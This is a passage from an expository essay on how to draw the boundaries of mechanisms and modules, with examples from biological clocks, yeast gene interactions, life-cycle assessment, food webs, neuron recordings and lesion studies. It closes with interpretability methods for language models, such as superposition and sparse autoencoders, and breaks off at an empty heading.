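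He answers by representing the system as a network and looking for densely connected modules. He says these stand out "on principled grounds", and that a module is a mechanism when its members work together to produce a phenomenon that someone wants to explain. His test case is a 2009 study of the mammalian clock by Zhang and colleagues, who found more than 300 additional genes that are active in a daily rhythm and affect the clock's phase or amplitude. They treated these genes' proteins as external factors that interact with the core clock, because the genes were much less interconnected than the clock's known parts.

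Feedback within the module gives Bechtel a further reason to treat it as a unit. A pulse of light early in the night delays the clock, a pulse late in the night advances it, and a pulse during the day has no effect. In each case the light increases the activity of the same gene, *Per*, so to predict the result a biologist has to know what the rest of the feedback loop is doing at the time. Without feedback, the part that receives the light signal would always respond in the same way, and there would be little reason to group it with the others.

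The two views are compatible if we separate a module's core from its edge. A network can have a dense cluster whose outer members are hard to classify, just as a town can have an obvious centre but no obvious edge. Similarly, Levy and Bechtel accept that modules correspond to familiar mechanisms but find no clear boundaries around them. On this reading, biologists discover that the core clock proteins belong together, but decide how many of the less connected ones to include.

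But the network method doesn't support the cores quite as much as Bechtel suggests. As the ring of cliques showed, network algorithms can merge even very dense clusters, so the cores themselves need checking by other means. Bechtel cites one such check. Researchers clustered the metabolic network of the bacterium *E. coli* and found modules close to the mechanisms biologists had already identified by traditional methods, though often with additional components.

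### The realist reply

Kaiser finds one reply in the work of the philosopher Stuart Glennan, and she thinks Craver is also committed to it. On this view, scientists' interests affect which phenomenon they choose to study, but once they have specified it precisely enough, the boundary of its mechanism is fixed regardless of anyone's interests. Kaiser agrees that depending on phenomena does not by itself make boundaries unreal.

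This reply deals with several of the antirealist's examples. SIRT1 can belong to both the clock and a metabolic mechanism, because these are mechanisms for different phenomena. A realist can also allow mechanisms to change with conditions. Levy and Bechtel describe an experiment in which researchers searched 418 yeast genes for pairs whose combined mutations affected growth differently than their separate effects would predict. The researchers found 1,905 such pairs under normal conditions and 2,297 after adding a chemical that damages DNA, and most pairs appeared under only one of the two conditions. The realist can say that growth with the chemical and growth without it are different phenomena.

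Even a precisely defined phenomenon may not determine one boundary. Suppose a cell's clock has a period of 24.0 hours, and the phenomenon is that the period stays between 23.5 and 24.5 hours. Reducing the activity of either of two genes lengthens the period by 0.3 hours. If a biologist tests the genes separately, the period stays within the range and neither gene seems to matter. If she reduces both at once, the period becomes 24.6 hours and the pair does matter, even though the two effects just add together. Whether the genes matter therefore depends on how large a change she makes, although the phenomenon and the biology are the same in both cases.

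The realist could specify the phenomenon more exactly, as a period of 24 hours, to the second, in this particular cell. Both genes then count as parts of the clock, but so does anything else that shifts the period by a second, perhaps including the temperature of the dish. This boundary is sharp, but it includes far more than any biologist would call the clock. To exclude the dish, the realist needs a further rule for separating components from background conditions, and some cases are indeterminate under Craver's own test. A sharp outer boundary also wouldn't determine how to divide what lies inside it, as the quarter-neuron example showed.

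The boundary therefore still depends on a chosen threshold, but this concedes less to the antirealist than it may seem. Someone who counts the towns with more than 10,000 inhabitants has chosen the number 10,000, but the count can still be right or wrong. Similarly, once biologists have specified the phenomenon, the size of the intervention and the smallest effect they care about, experiments can show whether a gene qualifies.

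Kaiser raises an objection to Bechtel on the realist's behalf. If mechanisms have no boundaries, it is indeterminate what belongs to them, so mechanisms do not exist and the world consists of loose entities and activities. This conclusion does not seem to follow, because membership in the clock may be indeterminate for some of the 300 genes but not for *Per*, which any reasonable threshold would include.

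The realist's reply also leaves the choice of phenomenon to the investigator, and in studies of human affairs that choice can do harm. Boundary critique, a tradition in systems thinking that began with C. West Churchman, treats the boundary of a planning problem as a value judgement about whose concerns count. If planners define an airport as a system of aircraft, passengers and runways, they leave the people who live under the flight path outside the system. Werner Ulrich's *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning* (1983) proposes twelve questions for exposing these judgements, including who ought to benefit from a plan and who speaks for the people it affects but does not involve. Gerald Midgley's *Systemic Intervention* (2000) examines how people and issues become marginal when one group draws a narrow boundary and another draws a wider one. Boundary critique concerns which questions to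 ask, so it is compatible with realism about the answers. Once someone has decided that the noise under the flight path matters, a planner can measure it accurately.

### The dispute over one true decomposition of a neural network

The same disagreement has arisen in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain trained neural networks by finding the mechanisms inside them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) describes one of the field's aims as "carving neural networks at their joints", an image that goes back to Plato. A 2024 review by Bereska and Gavves similarly describes a search for a network's "ground truth" features.

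Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, object that this way of speaking assumes, without argument, that a network has one natural decomposition regardless of what researchers want to explain. This assumption affects how researchers interpret their results. When a method's settings change how many features it finds, they tend to treat the variation as a failure to find the true set, but it may not be a failure if there is no true set.

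Williams and colleagues argue mainly from biology, where scientists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules. A neuron's firing can be a single step in one explanation, while another explains the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is more mechanistic or more real than the other, and which one matters most depends largely on the researcher's aim. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models that serve different aims and may divide the system differently. Someone who wants to control a network's outputs may need to divide it into different parts than someone who wants to detect deception.

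The argument from levels is too weak to support the conclusion Sharkey and colleagues draw from it. A network could have several levels and still have one correct decomposition at each, just as a body divides naturally into organs and an organ into cells. To show that even a single level has no single correct decomposition, a pluralist needs something like Wimsatt's fruit fly, which equally good descriptions divide along different boundaries.

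Trained networks may well be like this. They seem closer to Levins's evolved systems than to an engineer's circuit, because training adjusts all the parts together. Researchers have also found different circuits that account for the same behaviour about equally well. But these rival decompositions might be imperfect approximations to a better one that nobody has found. Researchers could check whether the useful decompositions nest. If the parts in the coarser ones are always unions of parts in the finer ones, a single hierarchy could account for all of them. If parts from different decompositions keep partly overlapping instead, even as methods improve, the case for one natural set of boundaries becomes much weaker.

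### Pluralism without "anything goes"

People who deny that a system has one true decomposition could mean that it has many useful decompositions, that none of them is privileged, or that any decomposition is as good as any other. These claims differ greatly in strength, but they are easy to confuse.

Almost everyone can accept that many useful decompositions exist. One decomposition could still be privileged, because the useful ones might all be simplified versions of a single detailed one. Some decompositions can also be worse than others, just as a city map with the streets in the wrong places is not useful even if several other maps of the city are.

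Even if no decomposition is privileged, some can be worse than others. In the building with four equally linked cubicles, grouping by room was no better than grouping across the rooms. But if we group each cubicle with the one diagonally opposite, the temperature difference between the groups fades twice as fast. If we want groups that keep separate temperatures, two partitions are equally good and the third is worse. Some divisions of larger systems also work better than others, as Yu and colleagues found for the electricity network and Shilov and colleagues for the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B.

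Williams and colleagues propose judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention in different research contexts. By that standard, a set of parts that gives wrong predictions about what an ablation will do is a bad one, whatever the researcher's interests. The standard also leaves open whether some decomposition is privileged. If one set of parts turned out to be best for every purpose, from controlling outputs to detecting deception, a pluralist would have a good reason to prefer it everywhere. Researchers have to compare the best parts for different purposes to find out how much they differ.

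## What a decomposition leaves out

Even a decomposition that is useful for prediction and intervention ignores some interactions, which can lead to errors in two ways. Investigators who ignore everything outside a boundary miss any influence that leaves the system, passes through the surroundings and comes back. They also miss joint effects if they study the parts one at a time, because the effect of changing several components together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Either error can be large even when each ignored interaction looks too small to matter.

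### The feedback that a boundary cuts off

In a linear system, we can write down exactly what a boundary omits. Let x_I be the list of activity levels inside the boundary and x_O the list outside it. A matrix A holds the strength of every interaction. Its block A_II contains the effects of the inside parts on each other, A_OI the effects of the inside on the outside, A_OO the effects of the outside parts on each other, and A_IO the effects of the outside on the inside. If the inside also receives a constant input b, the system settles where

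x_I = A_II x_I + A_IO x_O + b

x_O = A_OI x_I + A_OO x_O

Solving the second equation for x_O and substituting the result into the first gives

x_I = [A_II + A_IO (I − A_OO)⁻¹ A_OI] x_I + b

where I on its own is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. An investigator who ignores the outside keeps A_II and drops the term A_IO (I − A_OO)⁻¹ A_OI. Read from right to left, this term follows an influence as it goes out, travels around the outside and returns. As long as activity outside dies down instead of growing without limit, the inverse in the middle equals I + A_OO + A_OO² + …, so it adds up the routes that pass through one outside part, two outside parts, and so on.

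Suppose there is one part inside, x, and 100 parts outside, each called y:

x = 0.5x + (the sum of 100 terms 0.05y) + 1, with each y = 0.05x

Each outside part returns 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, of x to itself. A hundred of them return 0.25 of x, so x = 0.75x + 1, and x is 4. If we drop the 100 weak links, x = 0.5x + 1, and x is 2. We would have missed this difference by inspecting the links one at a time, because each is a tenth as strong as x's effect on itself, and removing a single outside part lowers x only from 4 to 3.96.

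Leaving out the same surroundings also causes a larger error when the subsystem amplifies its own activity more strongly. If x feeds back on itself with strength *a* and receives feedback of strength *f* through the surroundings, the full response is 1/(1 − *a* − *f*) and the truncated one is 1/(1 − *a*), so the investigator misses a fraction *f*/(1 − *a*) of the total. With *f* at 0.25, the missed fraction is a quarter when *a* is zero, half when *a* is 0.5, and five-sixths when *a* is 0.7.

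The hundred links add up because they all push in the same direction. If half of the outside parts lowered x instead of raising it, their contributions would cancel and dropping them all would cause no error. The returning influence can also be weak, as economists have found for trade between regions. When demand rises in one region, its firms buy more from a second region, whose firms then buy more from the first. In *Interregional feedbacks revisited from a global value chain perspective*, Dietzenbacher and Lahr measure this feedback as the difference between a model of all the regions and a model of one region alone. Earlier studies generally found it relatively small, and Dietzenbacher and Lahr found it was still small when they compared a model of the world economy with models of single countries.

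### Truncation error in life-cycle assessment

Boundaries cause larger errors in life-cycle assessment, which adds up the emissions or resources that go into a product. The analyst collects detailed data on the factory and its main suppliers but leaves out more distant suppliers, assuming they contribute little. The contribution left out is the truncation error. *Errors in Conventional and Input-Output-based Life-Cycle Inventories* (Lenzen, 2000) estimated that it varies with the product but can be around 50%.

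He could estimate what analysts had left out because national statistics offices publish input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. If A now stands for the purchases that each industry needs to produce one unit of output, and Q for each industry's direct emissions per unit, the total emissions per unit are

M = Q (I − A)⁻¹ = Q + QA + QA² + …

The inverse has the same form as the one in the feedback formula. The first term covers the factory, the second its suppliers, and the third its suppliers' suppliers. Here the analyst wants the emissions of every firm along the chain, so an influence counts even if it never returns to the factory. This helps explain why truncation errors can be large while feedback between regions is small.

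The series can converge slowly. In *Uncertainty in IO-based LCI*, Lenzen reports that, for energy use in the Australian economy, the analysis of electricity generation was acceptably complete after about 100 suppliers, because power stations use so much energy directly. For the other industries, even following about 10,000 supply chains would have captured less than 80% of the energy, and in some cases only about half.

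Lenzen explains that the error does not necessarily cancel when comparing two products, even if both studies stop at the same stage. If the supply chain for plastic bottles converges faster than the one for glass bottles, stopping both at the same stage leaves out more of the glass supply chain and may make glass bottles look better than they are.

Input-output tables have errors of their own. They lump different products together, so they can describe the average motor vehicle but not a particular electric car. Most individual entries in the Australian tables were uncertain by 20% to 80%, but the resulting totals for energy were uncertain by only about 10% to 20%, because random errors partly cancel when many entries are added. Truncation errors do not cancel when products are added together, because they always make the total too low. Researchers have disputed whether truncation or lumping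 products together causes the larger error. *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) will likely yield more accurate results*, a reply to Yang and colleagues, argues that truncation does in an example economy whose industries depend on each other about as much as those in real economies.

Later estimates of truncation vary widely. *Hybridization of complete PLCA and MRIO databases* (Agez, Wood and colleagues, 2020) lists studies that found 50% to 70% for five services, 20% to 75% for products including desktop computers and cement, and 21% to 32% for an Australian database. Some studies of renewable energy report more than 100%, which is possible only if they express the missing part as a share of the truncated total. When Agez and colleagues filled gaps across a large international database, the estimated effect on global warming rose by a median of 7% and a mean of 14%.

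The lower figures do not refute Lenzen's, because Agez and colleagues corrected only the omissions that their partly automated method could readily identify, and they expect further work to produce larger corrections. Nobody can observe the complete total. Ward, Wenz and colleagues (2018) note in *Truncation Error Estimates in Process Life Cycle Assessment Using Input‐Output Analysis* that most estimates compare a study with an artificially constructed complete system. It seems that truncation is often too large to ignore, but 50% is not a typical figure that analysts could use to correct their results.

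### Indirect effects in food webs

Truncation makes a total too small. In a food web, leaving out indirect routes can also give an effect the wrong sign. In a pulse experiment, ecologists briefly change the numbers of one species and watch how the others respond as the system recovers. In a press experiment, they maintain the change, often by removing a species altogether, until the others settle at new levels. A pulse can reveal the direct interactions, but the result of a press combines them with the effects of every indirect route through other species.

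Suppose a predator eats two prey species, and the second competes with the first. Adding one unit of predator directly lowers the first species by 0.1 and the second by 0.4. Each unit of the second species lowers the first by 0.5, so the drop in the second raises the first by 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. The predator's net effect on the first species is a gain of 0.1, and removing the predator makes that species decline. But if each unit of the second species lowers the first by 0.2 instead of 0.5, the indirect gain is only 0.08, and the predator's net effect is a loss of 0.02. An ecologist needs to know how strongly the two prey species compete to predict even whether the first will rise or fall when the predator is removed.

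A real web has many such routes. Ecologists calculate net effects by inverting the matrix of direct interactions, which combines all the routes. In 1988 Peter Yodzis did this for webs whose interaction strengths he had to assign at random within plausible limits. The results of this and similar studies depended so heavily on the assigned values that many researchers thought it almost impossible to predict how a web would respond to a disturbance.

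Montoya, Woodward and colleagues (2009), in *Press perturbations and indirect effects in real food webs*, repeated the calculation for nine webs with much better data: an estuary with 86 species, a stream with 31 common species, and seven soils. The predator's net effect on its prey was positive in 40% of predator-prey links, and this tended to happen where the predator's direct effect was weak. In seven of the nine webs, species with few links had larger net effects on the rest of the web than species with many. An ecologist who kept only the strongest links or the best-connected species could therefore leave out much of what determines the response.

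Montoya and colleagues calculated these figures with a linear model of small changes, using interaction strengths estimated from feeding rates or body sizes. They did not remove predators from the nine ecosystems and measure the effect on prey. The calculations still show that a complete and correct list of who eats whom is not enough to predict which species will benefit when another disappears.

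### Measurements that absorb the outside

So far, we have assumed that the investigator knows the direct interactions inside the boundary and ignores the rest. But often the only data come from the inside parts while they are still connected to the outside. In a model fitted to such data, the influence that returns from the outside is included in the interactions attributed to the inside parts.

In *The hidden complexity of simple models*, Taylor discusses a 1969 study of four kinds of protozoa that competed for food. The fitted model described the populations fairly well, but in three of the six pairs, one species appeared to benefit from the other while harming it, as a predator does with its prey. The model left out the bacteria that all four species ate. Taylor suggests that the protozoa may have affected each other only through these bacteria.

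To see how far such results can mislead, Taylor simulated a community of three plants, two herbivores and three omnivores, then fitted a model to the five animal species alone. The model closely reproduced their changes in numbers, but it wrongly showed two of the species below the top consumer eating it. Averaging over many starting conditions removed some of these errors but not all. The fit worsened as he hid more species, but because it was close even without the plants, a good fit is weak evidence that the boundary encloses everything that matters. Taylor accepts that some hidden species are harmless, for example if they settle so quickly that their effect is constant, but he wants ecologists to show this rather than assume it.

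Neuroscientists face the same difficulty, because they usually record from a small fraction of the neurons in a circuit. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* (Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues, 2017) derives a formula for the interaction that an experimenter would measure between two recorded neurons. The measured interaction equals the true interaction plus a contribution from every path between them through unrecorded neurons, so the correction has the same form as the feedback term above. For example, if neuron 1 excites both neuron 2 and a hidden neuron 3, and neuron 3 inhibits neuron 2, then neuron 1 will appear to excite neuron 2 briefly and inhibit it afterwards, although its direct effect is purely excitatory.

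In a large network, whether hidden neurons matter depends on how connection strength changes with network size. If a typical connection has strength J, a path through one hidden neuron has strength of about J². With N hidden neurons and a random mixture of excitation and inhibition, these paths partly cancel, and their combined strength is about √N × J², which is √N × J times the strength of a direct connection. As the network grows, this ratio shrinks towards zero if J is proportional to 1/N, but stays the same if J is proportional to 1/√N.

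Brinkman and colleagues found this difference in simulations of three types of network. With the weaker connections, vast numbers of hidden neurons had almost no effect. With the stronger ones, the measured interactions typically differed from the true ones by up to half their true size. They cite experiments on cultured neural tissue that fit the stronger scaling better. Better measurements of the recorded neurons may not solve the problem, since two different hidden circuits produced almost the same measured interaction.

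### Redundancy and conjunction

Removing parts one at a time can mislead even when the investigator has left nothing outside the boundary. In the example with 100 weak links, removing one outside part lowered x by about 0.04. The 100 separate effects sum to 3.96, but removing all the outside parts together lowers x by only 2. The sum is too large because each part's contribution passes through a loop that the others help to maintain.

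For two parts, A and B, let E(A) be the loss of output when we remove A, E(B) the loss when we remove B, and E(AB) the loss when we remove both. The joint effect is

J(A, B) = E(AB) − E(A) − E(B)

Three devices each produce one unit of light. In the first, two bulbs supply half a unit each. In the second, one bulb supplies the full unit, and an automatic switch turns on an equally bright spare if that bulb fails. The third is a torch, which needs both its bulb and its battery.

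| Device | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two half-strength bulbs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Bulb and spare (redundancy) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Bulb and battery (conjunction) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

When two bulbs are redundant, removing either one alone has no visible effect, so an investigator might conclude that neither gives any light. In a conjunction, such as a torch that needs both its battery and its bulb, removing either part loses all the light. Someone who used single removals to divide up the credit would therefore credit all the light to each part, which adds up to twice what the torch produces.

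Removing whole groups solves this if the partition puts both bulbs of the redundant pair in the same group, because removing that group turns out the light. If the bulbs are in different groups, an investigator can remove the groups one at a time, find no effect, and so miss the interaction that would have shown that the boundary was in the wrong place.

Joint effects also take many more tests to find. Removing each part of a 100-part system takes 100 tests, but removing each pair takes 4,950 and each triple takes 161,700. Testing every part and every pair can still miss an effect, because three parts can back each other up so that the output fails only when all three are gone. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible combinations of 100 parts, so investigators have to make assumptions about the ones they do not test.

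### Shapley values

One way to summarise these combinations is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. We start with no parts, add them one at a time, and credit each with the resulting change in output. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of adding the parts. The values always add up to the difference in output between the complete system and one with no parts, so the redundant bulbs get credit and the torch's light is counted only once. For large systems, investigators estimate the averages from a sample of orders.

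The averages discard the information that distinguishes the three devices. In the redundant pair, whichever bulb arrives first gets all the credit, so each averages 0.5. In the torch, whichever part arrives second gets all the credit, so each again averages 0.5. The two half-strength bulbs also have values of 0.5. Someone who saw only these values could not predict whether removing one part would put out all of the light, half of it or none.

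The same happens in larger systems. Suppose a device works only if A works and at least one of B and C works. Of the six orders in which the parts can be added, A completes the device in four, and B and C in one each, so the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Removing A eliminates the whole output, while removing B alone has no effect. B and C rightly receive some credit, but their values don't show that each can substitute for the other. Shapley values are therefore better suited to ranking parts by overall importance than to deciding which parts belong together, for which the joint effects are more useful.

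### Double and triple gene deletions in yeast

Yeast has about 6,000 genes, and cells missing any one of most of these genes still grow under laboratory conditions. This does not mean that a cell could do without all of them at once. In 2016, Costanzo and colleagues reported on the joint effects of mutations in more than 23 million strains, each with mutations in two genes, covering most of the possible pairs. The double mutant grew worse than expected for about 550,000 pairs and better than expected for about 350,000.

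Geneticists usually define the "expected" effect differently from the formula above. If one mutation reduces growth to 80% of normal and another reduces it to 50%, they expect the double mutant to grow at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The additive formula instead adds the losses of 20 and 50 points and predicts 30%. A double mutant that grows at 40% therefore shows a joint effect under the additive formula but none under the geneticists' definition. Both definitions are valid, but investigators have to choose one before they can say that two parts interact. Complete redundancy, in which removing either part alone causes no loss but removing both causes total loss, counts as a joint effect under either definition.

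Most pairs showed no joint effect, so testing genes one at a time gives a reasonable first approximation. But single deletions miss the joint effects that do occur, and Costanzo and colleagues used these to recover modules. They grouped genes that had similar patterns of joint effects with the rest of the genome, and the groups corresponded to known protein complexes, pathways and larger processes in the cell.

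In 2018, Kuzmin and colleagues tested about 200,000 yeast triple mutants and found roughly 3,000 that grew worse than the single and pairwise effects would predict. These three-way effects tended to be weaker than the pairwise ones and were more likely to connect genes from distant processes. The researchers estimated that yeast has about 100 times as many three-way interactions as pairwise ones, but they extrapolated this from a small sample. Yeast's 6,000 genes form about 36 billion triples, and the experiment covered roughly one in 180,000. If the estimate is approximately right, a partition based on pairwise effects will leave out many weak interactions that cross its boundaries, and the earlier example shows that weak interactions can add up.

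### Silencing and lesions in brains

Neuroscientists can rarely test so many combinations, but a well-chosen pair of interventions can still be informative. In 2016, Li and colleagues studied mice that had to briefly remember which movement to make next. During the delay, neural activity in a frontal part of the motor cortex, in both hemispheres, predicts the movement. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this experiment to show how several interventions can distinguish between explanations that one intervention cannot.

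When Li and colleagues briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity was disturbed but quickly returned to the pattern that predicted the mouse's movement. When they silenced both, the pattern did not recover by the end of the delay. Each hemisphere could therefore restore the other, so the recovery after silencing one does not show that the plan is stored elsewhere. After they cut the fibres that connect the hemispheres, each could still maintain the activity on its own. Hu and colleagues describe the hemispheres as partially redundant modules with selective coupling between them. Treating them as separate subsystems is reasonable for explaining how a plan lasts through an undisturbed delay, but it leaves out the interaction that restores the plan after a disturbance.

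The effect of removing a part also depends on how long the investigator waits before measuring it. In 2015, Otchy and colleagues studied zebra finches, which learn a song and then repeat it with little variation. Temporarily silencing a brain region called Nif severely disrupted the song, but permanently destroying it disrupted the song for only a few days. If Nif contained something essential for the song, we would expect permanent damage to be at least as harmful in the long run.

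Otchy and colleagues traced the difference to a second region, HVC, which receives input from Nif and helps to control the song. The sudden loss of that input disturbed HVC's activity, and the song recovered as HVC returned to normal over the following days. The immediate effect of silencing Nif therefore exaggerated Nif's own contribution to a learned song. In other cases, a late measurement can understate a missing part's contribution, because other parts may have taken over its function. In language models, later components can partly compensate for an ablated attention head even within a single run.

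### Lesions of a simulated microprocessor

Nobody yet knows how a brain works, so it is hard to tell how often lesion studies lead to wrong conclusions. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscientists' methods to a system that engineers already understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles, running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game would still start.

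Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 affected one or two of the games, and some of these transistors were necessary only for Donkey Kong. The chip's transistors carry out general operations, such as adding or storing a binary digit, and a fault affects one game and not another because the games rely on different operations. A researcher who treated the games as separate abilities might call the transistors that only Donkey Kong needs "Donkey Kong transistors", although no part of the chip is specialised for that game.

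The experiment is a limited argument against lesion studies. A single transistor is a very small unit, and disabling a whole register or adder might have given clearer results. Whether a game starts is also a crude measure of what the chip is doing. Single lesions also cannot show how many of the 1,565 apparently unimportant transistors had backups and how many did nothing in these games. The experiment still shows that an investigator can have accurate results from every possible single lesion and fail to identify the parts an engineer would name.

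### Too many modules or too few

Investigators who cannot find the right partition may still want to know which kind of mistake does less harm. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, studied this question in the design of products and organisations. They describe Intel's work on the Itanium chip, which involved as many as 500 engineers in separate teams. When one team altered its module to speed up signals, the change often disrupted other modules, and the teams responsible for those had to redo their work.

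Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated a design with 30 yes-or-no decisions, grouped into five true modules of six decisions each. Decisions interacted strongly within a module, and a few weak links connected the modules. Each decision contributed a score between 0 and 1 that depended on its own setting and the settings of the decisions that affected it. The design's performance was the average of these scores, so a random design scored about 0.5.

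The designers in the simulation did not know the true modules. They divided the 30 decisions into one to 30 equal groups, each with its own team. In every round, each team considered changing one of its decisions and made the change if it improved its own group's score. Ethiraj and Levinthal ran each version 100 times and averaged the results.

After 100 rounds, designs with the correct five groups had levelled off at 0.680, while designs with a single group had reached 0.663 and were still improving slowly. By round 1,000, the single-group designs had reached 0.685. A single group is slow because it tries only one change per round, but it accounts for every interaction. With 30 groups, performance stopped improving after about ten rounds and fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575. Each team kept making changes that helped its own decision and harmed others, and the other teams then did the same.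 Small mistakes mattered little, since designs with three or six groups did about as well as those with five.

The result depends partly on how the designers search. When teams could only copy whole groups of decisions from better-performing rivals, having too many groups was less harmful than having too few, because copying a large group brings in bad decisions along with good ones. When teams could also make their own changes, having too many groups was again the worse mistake. Each group beyond five then added an average of 0.0075 to the loss, and each group short of five added 0.0059. This difference per group is modest, and much of the difference in total loss arises because designers can have up to 25 groups too many but only four too few.

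Ethiraj and Levinthal advise designers who are unsure to err towards fewer, larger modules. This advice applies only partly to investigators, who want to understand a system rather than improve it, because a very large module may be too complicated to understand. The simulation also varied only the number of groups and always formed them from consecutive decisions, so it did not test the right number of groups with the wrong members. Still, merging two true modules only leaves investigators with more combinations to test within the group, whereas if they split a true module, they may never test the combination that matters.

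## Choosing the parts of a trained neural network

Researchers who study language models must also choose between large and small parts before they can look for a circuit. Two researchers studying the same behaviour will report circuits made of different parts if one works with attention heads and the other with neurons. Clustering the weight graph still requires this choice, because it groups nodes that the researcher has already picked. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the chosen unit as a hypothesis, which researchers can test by checking whether coarser or finer units account for the behaviour.

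### Neurons, attention heads and layers

The simplest candidates are the parts that the designers defined. Researchers with the same model will agree on where these parts are, and can ablate them directly. Together, the parts make up the whole network. The investigator only has to choose between layers, attention heads and neurons.

Some of these parts have recognisable functions. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. When "Aunt" appears again in a text that has already mentioned "Aunt Sally", an induction head retrieves the word that followed "Aunt" the first time, making "Sally" a more likely prediction.

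Many other parts have no single job. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to represent three features. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 0 |
| A number | −0.5 | 0.87 |
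| A quotation | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can measure how far the activations point in each feature's direction and ignore negative results. If only the French feature is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the layer detects only French. If the text is French and contains a number, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the layer detects the right two features at half strength. If all three features are present, they cancel and both neurons are at zero. The arrangement therefore works only if few features are active at once.

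Neuron 1 responds to all three features, so ablating it erases the French text feature and weakens the other two. An investigator who treats the neuron as a part groups three functions together and leaves some of two of them outside the boundary. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for many directions that are nearly perpendicular and interfere much less.

### Sparse autoencoders

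A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that researchers train to find such directions. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. For each recorded list of activations *x*, the SAE then does two things. Its encoder turns *x* into a much longer list *f*, in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry is the strength of one unit, and each unit has its own direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies the directions of the active units by their strengths and adds them up, which gives an approximate copy of *x*. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write this as

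f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

where σ sets negative or small values to zero, the W's are matrices and the b's are constants. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to reduce

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the activations and their copy. The second term penalises the SAE for using many units at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. S(f) is often the sum of the strengths. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the strongest units, and some add a term that brings unused units back into use.

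Researchers interpret a unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by reading the passages on which it is active, and they often find a single theme where individual neurons show a mixture. An SAE can therefore reveal a concept that the network represents across many neurons. The remainder, x − x̂, is the part of the activation x that the SAE's copy x̂ misses, and it has no named parts. If the remainder affects the behaviour under study, a circuit drawn over the SAE's features will omit that effect.

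The investigator chooses where to record the activations, how many units the SAE has (its dictionary size) and how few may be active. Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model, each with an average of 35 to 44 active units. Increasing the dictionary size 128-fold, from 768 to 98,304 units, reduced the average squared error from 2.72 to 1.14, leaving about 42% of the error.

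### Feature splitting and the search for canonical units

A larger dictionary reduces the error but also changes the features. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded plain text. Researchers call this feature splitting, and Williams and colleagues use it as their main example when they question whether a network has one true decomposition.

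Leask and colleagues asked whether SAE features could be canonical, meaning unique, complete and impossible to break into smaller ones. To test completeness, they inserted units from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the new unit carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they classified units by how closely their directions matched. Of the 1,536 units in the larger SAE, 657 had no close match in the 768-unit SAE. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE had therefore missed some features entirely, as well as merging others.

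To test whether features can be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. It had 2,304 units to describe 49,152 features, and used about four units for each. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into units for science and scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. To check the breakdowns, they gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's units and asked it to pick the feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

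The sparsity penalty helps explain why large dictionaries contain such compounds. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and shape, while a large one may learn nine, one for each combination. Suppose that the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and have length 1. Describing a blue square with two separate units takes a strength of 1 from each, so the penalty is 2λ. A single "blue square" unit that points halfway between them needs a strength of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both descriptions reproduce the activations exactly, so training favours the compound for its lower penalty, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

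The size of the dictionary changes which interactions appear in a circuit. "Blue" and "square" are separate parts in the small dictionary, so a researcher can look for a joint effect between them. The large dictionary has a single part for their combination, so nobody will look for an interaction inside it.

The evidence against canonical features is good but not conclusive. The second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the first SAE's directions, so the Einstein feature may contain something its pieces do not. Leask and colleagues studied just two language models and did not test the largest SAEs. They remain unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use the one that suits the task.

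### Features that change between training runs

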